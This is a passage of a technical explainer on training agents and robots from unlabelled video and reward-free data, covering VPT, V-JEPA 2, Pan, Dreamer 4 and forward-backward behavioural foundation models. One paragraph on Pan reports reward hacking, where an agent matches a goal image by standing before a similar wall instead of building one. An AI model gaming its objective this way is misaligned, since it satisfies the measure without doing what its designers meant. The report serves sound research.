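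$$-\log p_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:T})\ \text{ on the contractors' data},\qquad -\log\pi_\theta(\hat a_t\mid o_{1:t})\ \text{ on the online video}.$$

A small dataset is enough for the first model because it gets the whole clip as input, including what happens after each action. If the view swings left between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left, whatever the player was trying to do. The policy gets only the past, so it has the harder job of inferring what the player wants and how to achieve it.

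The clone learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table. This takes a proficient player about 50 seconds, or 1,000 actions, and OpenAI describes it as nearly impossible to learn by reinforcement learning from scratch. The clone also swam, hunted and ate, because players do those things. The loss does not favour any activity over another. A developer can later fine-tune the clone on a task, using either reward or more demonstrations. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building houses, the clone made basic items more reliably and went on to craft stone tools.

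Some actions leave no trace on the screen, which makes them hard to label correctly, and the policy is trained to imitate any wrong labels. The method also needs some recordings with action labels, made with the same controls as the unlabelled video. *Learning to play* (2025) extends it from Minecraft to a diverse set of games, all played with a keyboard and mouse or similar controls. A video of a human hand is harder to label for a robot, because no motor command produced the movement.

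### Codes for the change between two frames

Latent actions avoid the need to name the action. One network, $q_\phi$, compares two consecutive frames and outputs a short code $z_t$. A second network, $f_\theta$, receives the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame:

$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\ \big\|o_{t+1}-f_\theta(o_t,z_t)\big\|^2,\qquad z_t=q_\phi(o_t,o_{t+1}).$$

The code has to be small. Otherwise $q_\phi$ could pass the whole second frame through it, and the code would contain nothing resembling an action. In a game where a character moves one square up, down, left or right, four codes are enough for perfect prediction. Their numbering is arbitrary, so the developer needs a few recordings with real actions to find out that, say, code 3 means "left".

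If a second character wanders at random, there are 16 combinations of movements but still only four codes. The loss is lowest when the codes describe whichever movement changes more pixels, which may be the second character's. Camera shake causes the same problem in real footage.

According to *Learning to play*, most robotics work of this kind first trains a policy to output latent actions and later maps them to real ones. The optimal policy still reproduces the mixture of behaviours in the videos. Latent actions can also serve as inputs to a world model, which predicts what will be observed next. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that NVIDIA pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, with latent actions in place of motor commands. A second training stage adapts it to a particular robot. A real-time version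 generates ten frames a second and stays stable for over a minute, long enough to test a robot policy in it.

### Predicting frames or their features

A developer can also pretrain a model without any actions, by training it to predict what happens in the video. The model can generate the frames themselves, for example with the flow matching loss used for robot policies, or predict only *features*, the numbers a network uses to summarise a piece of video.

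Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, chose features. They hide parts of a clip and train an encoder $E_\theta$ and a predictor $P_\phi$ to recover the features of the hidden parts:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta}\ \big\|P_\phi\big(\Delta,E_\theta(x)\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\big\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the visible part, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta$ marks the positions of the gaps. An encoder that gave every video the same features would make the predictions perfect but useless. The targets therefore come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, and the operation $\mathrm{sg}$ stops training from adjusting the targets to suit the predictions.

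The argument for predicting features instead of pixels is that much of a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. In a video of a ball game, a model that generates pixels uses capacity on the position of each blade of grass, while a model that predicts features can ignore the grass and follow the ball. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. It did well at recognising motions and at anticipating what a person in a kitchen would do next, but it had no way to choose actions.

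### Pan and learning from states alone

The fourth approach comes closest to reinforcement learning. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), from the robotics start-up Pantograph, introduces Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pantograph treats internet video as a set of reinforcement learning trajectories that contain only observations. To replace the missing rewards, it uses later frames of a video as goals for the earlier part, a form of hindsight relabelling.

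Two useful functions then need no actions at all. The first is a value function $V(o,g)$, roughly the probability that the player will reach goal frame $g$ from frame $o$. The second is a distribution over the next frame for a player who is heading for $g$. Pantograph lists several ways to fit such functions, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. In a standard version, $g^+$ is a later frame from the same video, $g^-$ comes from a random video, and the loss is

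$$-\log\sigma\big(f(o,g^+)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(f(o,g^-))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1. At the optimum, $f(o,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid o)}{p(g)}$. For a fixed goal, the score therefore ranks frames by how likely the goal is to follow from them.

A value is normally defined for one policy, but online video comes from players of every level, and an expert at the foot of a cliff is more likely to reach the top than a beginner. Pantograph has the model infer the player's habits and skill from the earlier frames, so that one model can evaluate any player. The value therefore reflects what a player with those habits and that skill would probably do, which can fall well short of the best possible play.

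A smaller dataset with actions then turns these functions into an agent. A good value function already reflects long-term consequences, which are the hard part of planning in reinforcement learning, so the agent only has to find the action whose next frame has the highest value. In the two-route example, suppose the goal is a picture of a driver who has earned something. A policy conditioned on this goal averages 5.5, as it did with the label "paid". The value function assigns a 1/4 chance of reaching the goal to a driver on route A and a probability of 1 to a driver on route B, so an agent that maximises it always takes B and earns 8. If the picture instead shows a payoff of exactly 12, the same agent always takes A. Maximising the probability of reaching a goal is therefore a different objective from maximising average pay, and whether both lead to the same route depends on the goal the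 user chooses.

Pan can fight hostile creatures, search for particular objects, get through difficult jumping courses and build structures on command. Pantograph gave it goal images for tasks such as extending a cobblestone wall, building a small tower, and harvesting and replanting a crop. Pan had not trained on any of these goals specifically, and it also coped with quite varied environments it had not seen in training. In an online discussion, Alex, a Pantograph co-founder, said Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video and contrasted it with the Dreamer agents, which need a hand-written reward function for every task.

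The founder also acknowledged that Pan has no language skills, probably can't handle custom menus, and is much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games. Pan works only in Minecraft, so the claim that the method will extend to other games and to robots is still a prediction.

Pantograph also reports reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies its objective without doing what the designer meant. Image goals give an agent many ways to do this. For example, a picture of a finished wall shows only one view at one moment, so an agent could in principle match it by finding a similar wall and standing in front of it. Pretraining without rewards does not remove this problem, because a learned value works as a reward once the agent maximises it.

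### Planning with a world model

The most direct way to get behaviour from a world model is to search over actions when the robot has to move. To do this, Assran and colleagues froze their video encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network predicts the next frame's features from the earlier frames, the robot's actions and the position of its gripper. They call the recordings "unlabelled", meaning that they have no task descriptions or success labels, although they do include the actions.

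To carry out a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then

1. computes the picture's features, $z_g$;
2. tries many candidate sequences of actions and predicts the features $\hat z$ to which each one leads;
3. picks the sequence with the smallest distance $\|\hat z-z_g\|_1$;
4. carries out the start of it, takes a new camera image and plans again.

The system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with arms in two laboratories, using a single camera. Assran and colleagues had collected no data in either laboratory and used no task-specific training or reward. The distance to the goal picture takes the place of a reward, and the planner minimises it while the robot is working. The model's weights don't depend on the task. For longer tasks, the user also has to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and so does part of the planning.

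The planner judges each candidate by a single predicted future, so the quality of that prediction limits the quality of its choices. A predictor trained on absolute error tends to predict the median outcome. The median payoff on route A is 0, so the planner would correctly avoid it. But if A paid 12 on 60 per cent of trips and nothing on the rest, the median would be 12 and the planner would choose A, even though its mean payoff of 7.2 is below B's 8.

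### Dreamer 4 and imagined experience

Planning at every step is slow. A developer can instead train a policy inside the world model beforehand, using reinforcement learning without interacting with the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 this way in three phases, as described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

The world model has two networks. The first learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images with up to 90 per cent of their patches missing. The second learns to predict the compressed frames using a variant of flow matching that needs only four passes per frame, so the simulation runs in real time on a single graphics processor. When a clip has no action labels, a learned placeholder replaces the action.

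To get a policy and a reward model, the researchers add a task description and train the network to predict the recorded actions and rewards for the current step and the next eight. The policy is trained by behaviour cloning. The video predictions can't use the task description, so they depend on the agent's actions, not its goal. Without this restriction, a model that had often seen diamonds in clips labelled "get a diamond" could predict a diamond whatever the agent did.

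**Imagination training.** The policy acts inside the world model, starting from recorded situations. The reward model scores the imagined play, and a value network estimates what would follow beyond it. With $\mathcal D^+$ for the imagined steps that had a positive advantage and $\mathcal D^-$ for the rest, the policy loss is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big).$$

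$N$ is the number of imagined steps, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3. The last term keeps the policy close to the clone from the second phase, where the world model has the most data. The loss uses only the sign of each advantage, so a task with large rewards can't dominate the others.

In the two-route example, this third phase corrects the clone, which takes A on 80 per cent of trips and has a value of 4. Half of the trips that pay more than this are lucky trips by A and half are trips by B, while all the trips that pay less are by A. The update therefore moves probability towards B. The agent can take any number of imagined trips in the world model, but these can only reproduce the payoff frequencies in the recordings.

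Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The earlier *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) had reached diamonds without any human data, but its agents played the game for up to 100 million steps. Obtaining a diamond at all is easier than doing so reliably. Cloning still matters, partly because the discount factor is 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore counts for 5 per cent of its value and one 20,000 steps away for practically nothing, so the policy has to depend on nearer rewards and on copied behaviour to get through the early stages.

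Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the world model with action labels for only 100 of the dataset's 2,541 hours of play. In another test, the training data included action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model then had to predict the effects of actions in two other dimensions of the game, which appeared in its training data only as unlabelled video. It reached 76 and 80 per cent of the fully labelled model's scores on two measures of image similarity. These tests measured prediction, so they don't show that an agent could find diamonds with so few labels.

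Robot developers have also begun to use imagined experience. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with the robot policy π0.5 and a video world model. They had the robot attempt tasks such as scooping peanuts and opening a book, then fine-tuned the world model on these attempts, including the failures. They ran the policy inside the improved world model, used a second model to judge each imagined attempt, and trained the policy on the real and imagined successes with an ordinary flow matching loss. Reward only determined which attempts were used to train the policy. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the gain probably came from the real ones.

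### Predicting video and actions together

Both of these routes keep the world model and the choice of action apart. Zhu explains why one network can cover both. The joint distribution over the next action and the next observation splits in two ways:

$$p(a_t,o_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)\,p(a_t\mid h_t,o_{t+1}).$$

Predicting future video and actions together can be split into a policy followed by forward dynamics, or into video prediction followed by inverse dynamics. Only the video prediction can be learned from video without action labels. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the name *world-action model* for a robot policy that starts from a pretrained video or world model and learns to output actions as well. A vision-language-action model starts instead from a model trained to produce text about images. In Harvard's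 *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination*, Yilun Du, whose team built one of the video-based systems, explains the switch from language to video by saying that language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a recent open-weight example with 7 billion parameters. The company first pretrained a general model on video, images and audio, with an emphasis on video. It then adapted the model to robots by training it on video and actions together. FLUX 3 Action set a new record for success rate on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark for robot policies. It has less than half as many parameters as the previous best open model and runs up to 3.95 times as fast. Runway's *Praxis-1* is another open-weight model of this type.

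The joint loss contains no reward term. A perfect joint model of the two routes would generate a future on route A, along with the action that leads there, 80 per cent of the time, so it would average 4, the same as the clone. Good behaviour therefore has to come from good demonstrations, conditioning or later fine-tuning.

### Whether predicting frames yields sensible actions

In 2024, Liu and colleagues doubted that video generation could serve as a unified policy interface. They argued that predicting the next frame may not produce reasonable behaviour, because a loss for generating realistic video is not directly compatible with an objective that improves a policy through feedback.

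Taken literally, the objection holds for every system here. None of them acts on the strength of its video loss alone.

| System | Main source of knowledge | Source of actions | What selects the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of online video | Contractors' recordings and inferred labels | The players' own habits |
| Pan | About 500,000 hours of Minecraft video | A smaller dataset with actions | A goal image and a learned value |
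| V-JEPA 2 with planning | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours of robot recordings | Distance to a goal image |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft | Recorded mouse and keyboard actions | A learned reward model |
| FLUX 3 Action | Video, images and audio | Robot recordings | The demonstrators' behaviour |

But little data with action labels has been needed. V-JEPA 2 used more than 16,000 hours of plain video for every hour with robot actions. Prediction also contributes more than the objection suggests, even when the goal is to maximise return. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* tested agents in which either the reward signal or the image-reconstruction signal was stopped from shaping the internal representation. The agent depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, which is unrelated to the task.

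The objection is stronger when applied to realism. A screw that covers 200 pixels of a 640-by-360 image takes up less than a thousandth of it. A model can therefore lose track of the screw with almost no increase in pixel error, but a robot that has to fasten the screw will fail. Hafner and colleagues make a similar complaint about video models that generate varied, convincing scenes but get the precise physics of objects wrong. Guo and colleagues found that existing robot world models predict success too often because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

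Online video may have the same bias, since people tend to upload what went well. If drivers post only their successful trips, A again appears to yield 12 every time, so a planner with a perfect model of these videos chooses A and gets 3. Lowering the prediction loss would not help, but recording the policy's own failures, as Guo and colleagues do, works because it changes the data.

Liu and colleagues also suggested training on high-level results instead of pixels, but the evidence for this is divided. V-JEPA 2 is trained this way. FLUX 3 Action and Praxis-1 are based on models that generate images and video, and FLUX 3 Action's benchmark results suggest that this is not a great handicap. Leaderboards can't show which approach is better, because their entries also differ in data, size and architecture.

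Writing code is another way for an agent to act in a visual world. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents the goal of killing the game's final dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library, and won after 27 hours and 605 deaths. This task is much longer than any of Pan's, but it depended on a ready-made interface to the game, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. Liu and colleagues also want foundation agents to make some decisions for which there is nothing to film, such as how to manage a power grid or a wireless network.

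## Pretraining for many possible rewards

Most of the objectives so far train a model to predict recorded data, with reward introduced later, if at all. Pretraining can also maximise return for a family of rewards rather than for a single task. The agent then learns policies for these rewards before anyone knows which one a user will want.

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on data that contain states and actions but no rewards. Once someone specifies a reward, the agent must produce a good policy using only elementary computations, without more learning or planning, according to the definition in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). A *behavioural foundation model* is a model trained to do this.

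### The successor measure

An action's value combines where the policy will go with how much the designer pays for being there. The *successor measure* contains only the first part. It is the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in each state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\mid s,a,\pi).$$

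If the reward depends on the state reached, the action's value is this measure multiplied by the reward and summed over states:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s').$$

In the two-route example, the measure is a small table of probabilities, because each trip lasts one step.

| Choice | A pays its prize | A pays nothing | B pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
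| Route B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a prize of 12, route A is worth $\tfrac14\times12=3$ and route B is worth 8. If the prize rises to 40, A is worth 10, so the driver should switch to A. The table stays the same, so an agent that has stored it can switch without retraining. A behaviour clone would take A on 80 per cent of trips at either prize. The agent weights the prize by how often A pays it, so lucky trips don't mislead it the way they mislead a return-conditioned model.

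In longer tasks, the measure also depends on what the policy does later. Suppose an agent can take a safe exit worth 5 or walk to a junction, where the recorded policy turns towards a prize of 20 only one time in ten and otherwise gets nothing. Under that policy the junction is worth 2, so the agent takes the exit, although it could earn 20 by going to the junction and turning towards the prize. One policy's measure is enough to evaluate that policy for any reward, but finding the best policy for a new reward requires the measures of many policies.

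### Forward-backward representations

A complete table for a world with a million states would need a trillion entries for every action and policy. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced a way to compress it, called the forward-backward (FB) representation:

1. Label each policy with a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and write the policy as $\pi_z$.
2. Train two networks that each output $d$ numbers. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises the future after action $a$, and the backward network $B(s')$ summarises the ways to reach $s'$. Their inner product should be large if $s'$ is easy to reach:

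$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. This is a *low-rank factorisation*, which replaces a huge table with products of short vectors.

3. Substitute this into the formula for the action's value. The reward then appears only in a single vector, $z_r$:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\rho}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big].$$

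4. Train each policy $\pi_z$ to choose the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

When a user supplies a reward $r$, the agent computes $z_r$ and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. The value of an action under this policy is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which step 4 trained the policy to maximise. A policy is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest value under that policy. The method therefore gives an optimal policy for every reward if the factorisation and the maximisation are both exact.

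Two numbers per vector are enough for the two routes. Let $F$ be $(1,0)$ for route A and $(0,1)$ for route B. The recordings contain 20 trips on which A paid its prize, 60 on which it paid nothing, and 20 trips by B. The factorisation is then exact if $B$ is $(1.25,0)$ for both of A's outcomes and $(0,5)$ for B's. Averaging $B$ times the payoff over the hundred trips gives

$$z_r=\Big(\tfrac{20\times1.25\times12}{100},\ \tfrac{20\times5\times8}{100}\Big)=(3,8).$$

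These are the values of the two routes. With a prize of 40, the same calculation gives $(10,8)$.

The networks have to learn the measure from individual recorded steps. They can do so because the measure obeys a Bellman equation, meaning that the future from one step equals the next state plus the discounted future from there. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)-\gamma \bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb E\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big].$$

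Here $(s,a,s')$ is a recorded step, $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ would take next, $s^+$ is a random state from the data, and the bars mark copies of the networks that this update leaves unchanged. The first term makes predictions from consecutive steps agree. The second raises the inner product for the recorded next state $s'$.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this loss amounts to a regression on the ratio $M/\rho$. Pretraining therefore alternates between solving a prediction problem and maximising return. Nobody specifies the rewards that define these returns, since each randomly drawn $z$ represents one possible reward.

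A user can specify a task with a reward, a goal state or a demonstration. For a reward, the agent scores a sample of stored states and sets $z$ to the average of $r(s_i)B(s_i)$. For a goal state $g$, it uses $z=B(g)$, and for a demonstration, it sets $z$ to the average of $B$ over the demonstrated states. A user who wants to maximise a reward still has to write one, but can do so after training.

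### What the approximation loses

The guarantee holds for every reward only if the vectors are very long. Zheng and colleagues prove that their length $d$ must be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous movements. With shorter vectors, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated optimal values. If the two-route model has only one number per vector, one of its lowest-loss solutions represents route A correctly but gives route B a value of 0. The driver would then take A even if the reward for B were 8,000.

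*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states a more useful condition: the policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. If the reward is unrelated to all of them, its task vector is zero and contains no information. The loss selects features that help predict where the agent will go, but a user may care about something else.

Training may also fail to converge, because $F$ depends on the policies and the policies depend on $F$. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual convergence proof does not apply, and leave open whether the method converges. In a test world with only three states, it still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns the measure of the policy that collected the data and improves on that policy once. Its errors in the three-state world were about 100,000 times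 smaller. On benchmarks it outscored ordinary FB in eight of ten domains, with a large gain for a four-legged robot (645 against 246) and very small gains in several other domains. However, one improvement is sometimes not enough. At the junction described above, one-step FB would still take the safe exit.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that limited data cause a different error, in which FB overestimates the value of actions missing from its dataset. Its predicted values rise as the dataset gets smaller or poorer, even though the resulting policies do badly. In one experiment, Jeen removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset and tested whether policies could reach two goals. FB reached neither, while a conservative version that lowers the values of actions missing from the data reached both.

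The representation also assumes that the world always responds in the same way. In the example of the two cities whose routes swap roles, drivers in each mostly take the lottery. A model trained on the pooled trips, without being told which city each came from, values both routes at 4 and has no basis for choosing. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, show the same kind of averaging in grid worlds where the doors move between episodes. They add a transformer that reads a short reward-free trajectory, infers the current dynamics and passes a summary to $F$. A second version also groups the task vectors by dynamics. These changes raised returns to as much as twice those of the baselines and also helped with dynamics absent from training.

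Some aims cannot be written as a sum of rewards. An agent asked to try two actions equally often should choose between them at random, but ordinary FB may learn only policies that always choose the same one. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for randomness during training, so that the learned family of policies also includes ones that choose at random. The agent then searches the task vectors for the policy that best meets the aim. They prove that an ideal version of this family contains a nearly optimal policy, but the search for it is approximate.

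### FB-CPR and the pull towards human motion

A simulated humanoid is a hard test for this approach. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025), the humanoid's state has 358 numbers and its action has 69. Random exploration rarely produces anything useful with such a body, and the FB loss does little to favour some of the many policies it could learn over others. With a limited vector length and poor data, FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people want.

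Their method, FB-CPR, adds a pull towards human motion. The researchers used 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours in total, which contain body positions but no actions or task labels. Training proceeds as follows:

- The backward network converts each recording into a task vector by averaging $B$ over its states.
- A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell states from the recording apart from states that the policy with the same vector reaches.
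- The policy earns a bonus for states that the discriminator takes for human motion. A value network $Q_D$ estimates the future bonuses.
- The policy maximises $F(s,a,z)^\top z+\alpha Q_D(s,a,z)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull.

The discriminator receives the task vector as well as the state, so a walking policy must resemble walking, not just any human movement, to earn the bonus. The agent also practises in the simulator throughout pretraining, for 30 million steps.

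Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 unseen motions without further training. The first row below gives the best results from agents trained separately for each task. ASE is an earlier method that also uses motion data and needs no retraining.

| Method | Mean return | Poses reached (%) | Unseen motions tracked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate agent for each task | 249.7 | 98 | 94 |
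| ASE | 105.7 | 22 | 40 |
| FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48 | 83 |
| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66 | 84 |

Preparing for every reward therefore lowers the return. The smaller model achieved 61 per cent of the reward specialists' return, and the larger one 72 per cent. However, the smaller model needed only about 12 seconds to score the stored states, compute a task vector and run an episode. Planning in a perfect copy of the simulator gave a slightly higher return than the smaller model but took at least 30 minutes per episode.

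The difference in return overstates the difference in useful behaviour. Fifty people compared clips of FB-CPR and the specialists. They judged both about equally successful on the reward tasks, but found FB-CPR more natural in 83 per cent of cases and the specialists more natural in 4 per cent. A reward for moving forward does not penalise flailing arms, so a specialist is not trained to avoid them. The motion data add a preference for natural movement, which lowers return somewhat when the highest-scoring movement is unnatural.

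FB-CPR does more than imitate, since removing the $F^\top z$ term worsened both reward tasks and motion tracking. Online practice also mattered. An offline FB method performed substantially worse than FB-CPR even when it trained on all 30 million steps collected by an FB-CPR agent. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average return of 26 for plain FB on one crawling task, compared with 192 for FB-CPR. That gap reflects both the online practice and the motion data.

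The model still performs poorly on movements unlike those in its recordings, especially movements on the ground. It also has no information about objects or surroundings, so a user could not get it to fetch a cup, however well they wrote the reward.

### BFM-Zero on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) transferred this method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. They trained the model entirely in simulation, using 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long.

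A simulator knows the robot's exact position and speed, but the real robot has only its sensors. The policy therefore uses a short history of sensor readings and actions, while the networks that evaluate it during training receive the full simulated state. The researchers also varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise, and pushed it during training. A third value network penalises unsafe behaviour such as driving a joint to its limit. The policy maximises

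$$F^\top z+\lambda_D Q_D+\lambda_R Q_R,$$

where $Q_D$ again favours human-like motion and $Q_R$ contains the safety penalties. Only the first term values actions by the reward that the task vector represents, although the other two value networks also receive that vector. As with FB-CPR, the policy is not purely maximising the user's reward, and on a robot that can break this is deliberate.

Compared with an idealised version that had full information and no random variation, the deployable model did 2.5 per cent worse at tracking motions, 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 per cent worse on rewards. Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss on rewards partly to sparse reward functions, under which small mistakes do more harm. They suspect that the method of estimating the task vector also contributes, because different random samples of stored states give different vectors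 for the same reward, and a few of these worked very badly.

On the real robot, the same model followed dance motions, moved between target poses and acted on rewards for speed, crouching and raising the arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. After a hard shove it took several quick steps and then returned to its pose. These are demonstrations of selected tasks, without success rates, so they don't show how reliably the robot can do them.

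### Searching for a better task vector

The formula for $z_r$ may miss good policies that the model has already learned. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the policy network fixed and search for a better vector, adjusting a few hundred numbers instead of millions of weights.

Their first method, ReLA, starts from the part of the reward that the learned features $\varphi$ cannot express:

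$$Q_r^{\pi_z}=Q_{\varphi^\top z_r}^{\pi_z}+Q_{r-\varphi^\top z_r}^{\pi_z}.$$

The pretrained model already estimates the first term. A small new network learns the second from experience, and the agent moves $z$ in the direction that raises the total. The other method, LoLA, tries several vectors near $z_r$ for a few steps each and uses the pretrained values to estimate the return after those steps. It needs to restart from chosen states, which is usually impossible outside a simulator.

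Across 64 simulated tasks and four kinds of pretrained model, the search improved performance by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. LoLA also avoided the initial drop in performance that often occurs when developers fine-tune a policy's weights with reward. Much of the shortfall in zero-shot performance therefore comes from choosing the wrong policy from a family that contains better ones.

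BFM-Zero benefits from the same idea. When the robot stood on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso, it lost its balance within 5 seconds. Li and colleagues repeatedly sampled vectors and kept the best. The robot stood for more than 15 seconds with the resulting vector. A similar search over a sequence of vectors reduced the tracking error of a leap on a changed surface by about 29 per cent.

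Two extensions from 2026 rely less on new practice. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more often a policy would visit a recorded situation than the original agent did, which $F$ and $B$ already determine. It weights the recorded rewards by this ratio to estimate the policy's return, then searches for the vector with the highest estimate while penalising large departures from the data. *ABI* (2026) drops the family of policies. It learns a representation without rewards, then uses it to choose or adjust chunks of actions proposed by other, frozen policies. A cloned policy could then supply plausible actions, and the user's reward could be used to select among them.

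### Learning from a history of attempts

All of these methods require someone to specify the reward, or at least to score some states. An agent can also discover which actions lead to reward by trying them and remembering the results. *In-context reinforcement learning* gives the model its earlier observations, actions and rewards as input, often from several episodes of the same task. The model's behaviour improves as this history grows, while its weights stay fixed.

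The objective is still the average return over many tasks, but the policy's input now includes this history, written $C_t$, and the return adds up rewards across episodes. An early attempt can therefore be worth making for the information it provides. Suppose a driver makes ten trips in one of the two cities without being told which. Without memory, no policy averages more than 5.5 per trip. With memory, a reward of 8 on the first trip shows that the driver has found the safe route, while 0 or 12 shows that the other route is the safe one. The first trip still averages 5.5, but the driver can then take the safe route on the other nine for a reward of 8 each, which raises the overall average to 7.75.

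There are two well-known ways to train such a model. *Algorithm Distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, records a reinforcement learning algorithm as it improves on many tasks, then trains a transformer to predict its actions:

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\psi(a_t\mid o_t,C_t)\Big].$$

This is behaviour cloning in which the demonstration is a learner's whole course of learning. Rewards appear in the input but not in the loss. The model can still learn to act in ways that increase reward, because the recorded learner changed its actions in response to reward. If the history is long enough, this also largely avoids the problem of demonstrators who know something the model cannot observe, since the recorded learner's knowledge came from that same history. However, the loss does not train the model to learn faster than the algorithm it copies.

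DeepMind trained AdA (2023), an agent with memory, to maximise return directly on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It was rewarded over repeated attempts at each task. It learned to explore an unfamiliar task and then exploit what it had found, adapting about as quickly as people do.

### Robots that improve without weight changes

In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the distillation approach to vision-language-action models. They froze the robot policy π0.5 and added a module with memory that adjusts the information passed to the policy's action-producing part. They trained the module on histories recorded while the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO improved π0.5 on six simulated tasks. The table gives average success rates over those six tasks and six others.

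| Method | Uses reward | Changes weights on the task | Training tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | no | no | 48.6 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| RoboTTT | no | temporary memory weights only | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| VLRLA | yes | no | 66.2 | 60.6 |

With 128 trials per task, VLRLA's gain of 7.3 percentage points on new tasks is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But some of these tasks closely resemble the training tasks. For example, one new task was to place an object to the right of another, and training had included placing it to the left. The contribution of reward is less certain, because RoboTTT adapts from its history without reward information and came within 2 points of VLRLA on the new tasks.

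On two tasks, erasing the memory of a simpler version of VLRLA reduced its success to near zero. When it was given the first episode's history repeatedly, it improved once and then stopped, whereas with a growing history it kept improving.

In tests with a real robot arm, success at placing a starfruit in a vessel rose from 27 per cent in the first episode to 67 per cent in the fourth, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5. There were only 15 runs, so a single run changes the rate by almost 7 points. The model could also have learned to act more skilfully in later episodes without using the reward at all, because the later episodes in its training histories for this task were better. Shi and colleagues built those histories by letting a person correct none of each episode at first, then a third, two thirds and finally all of it.

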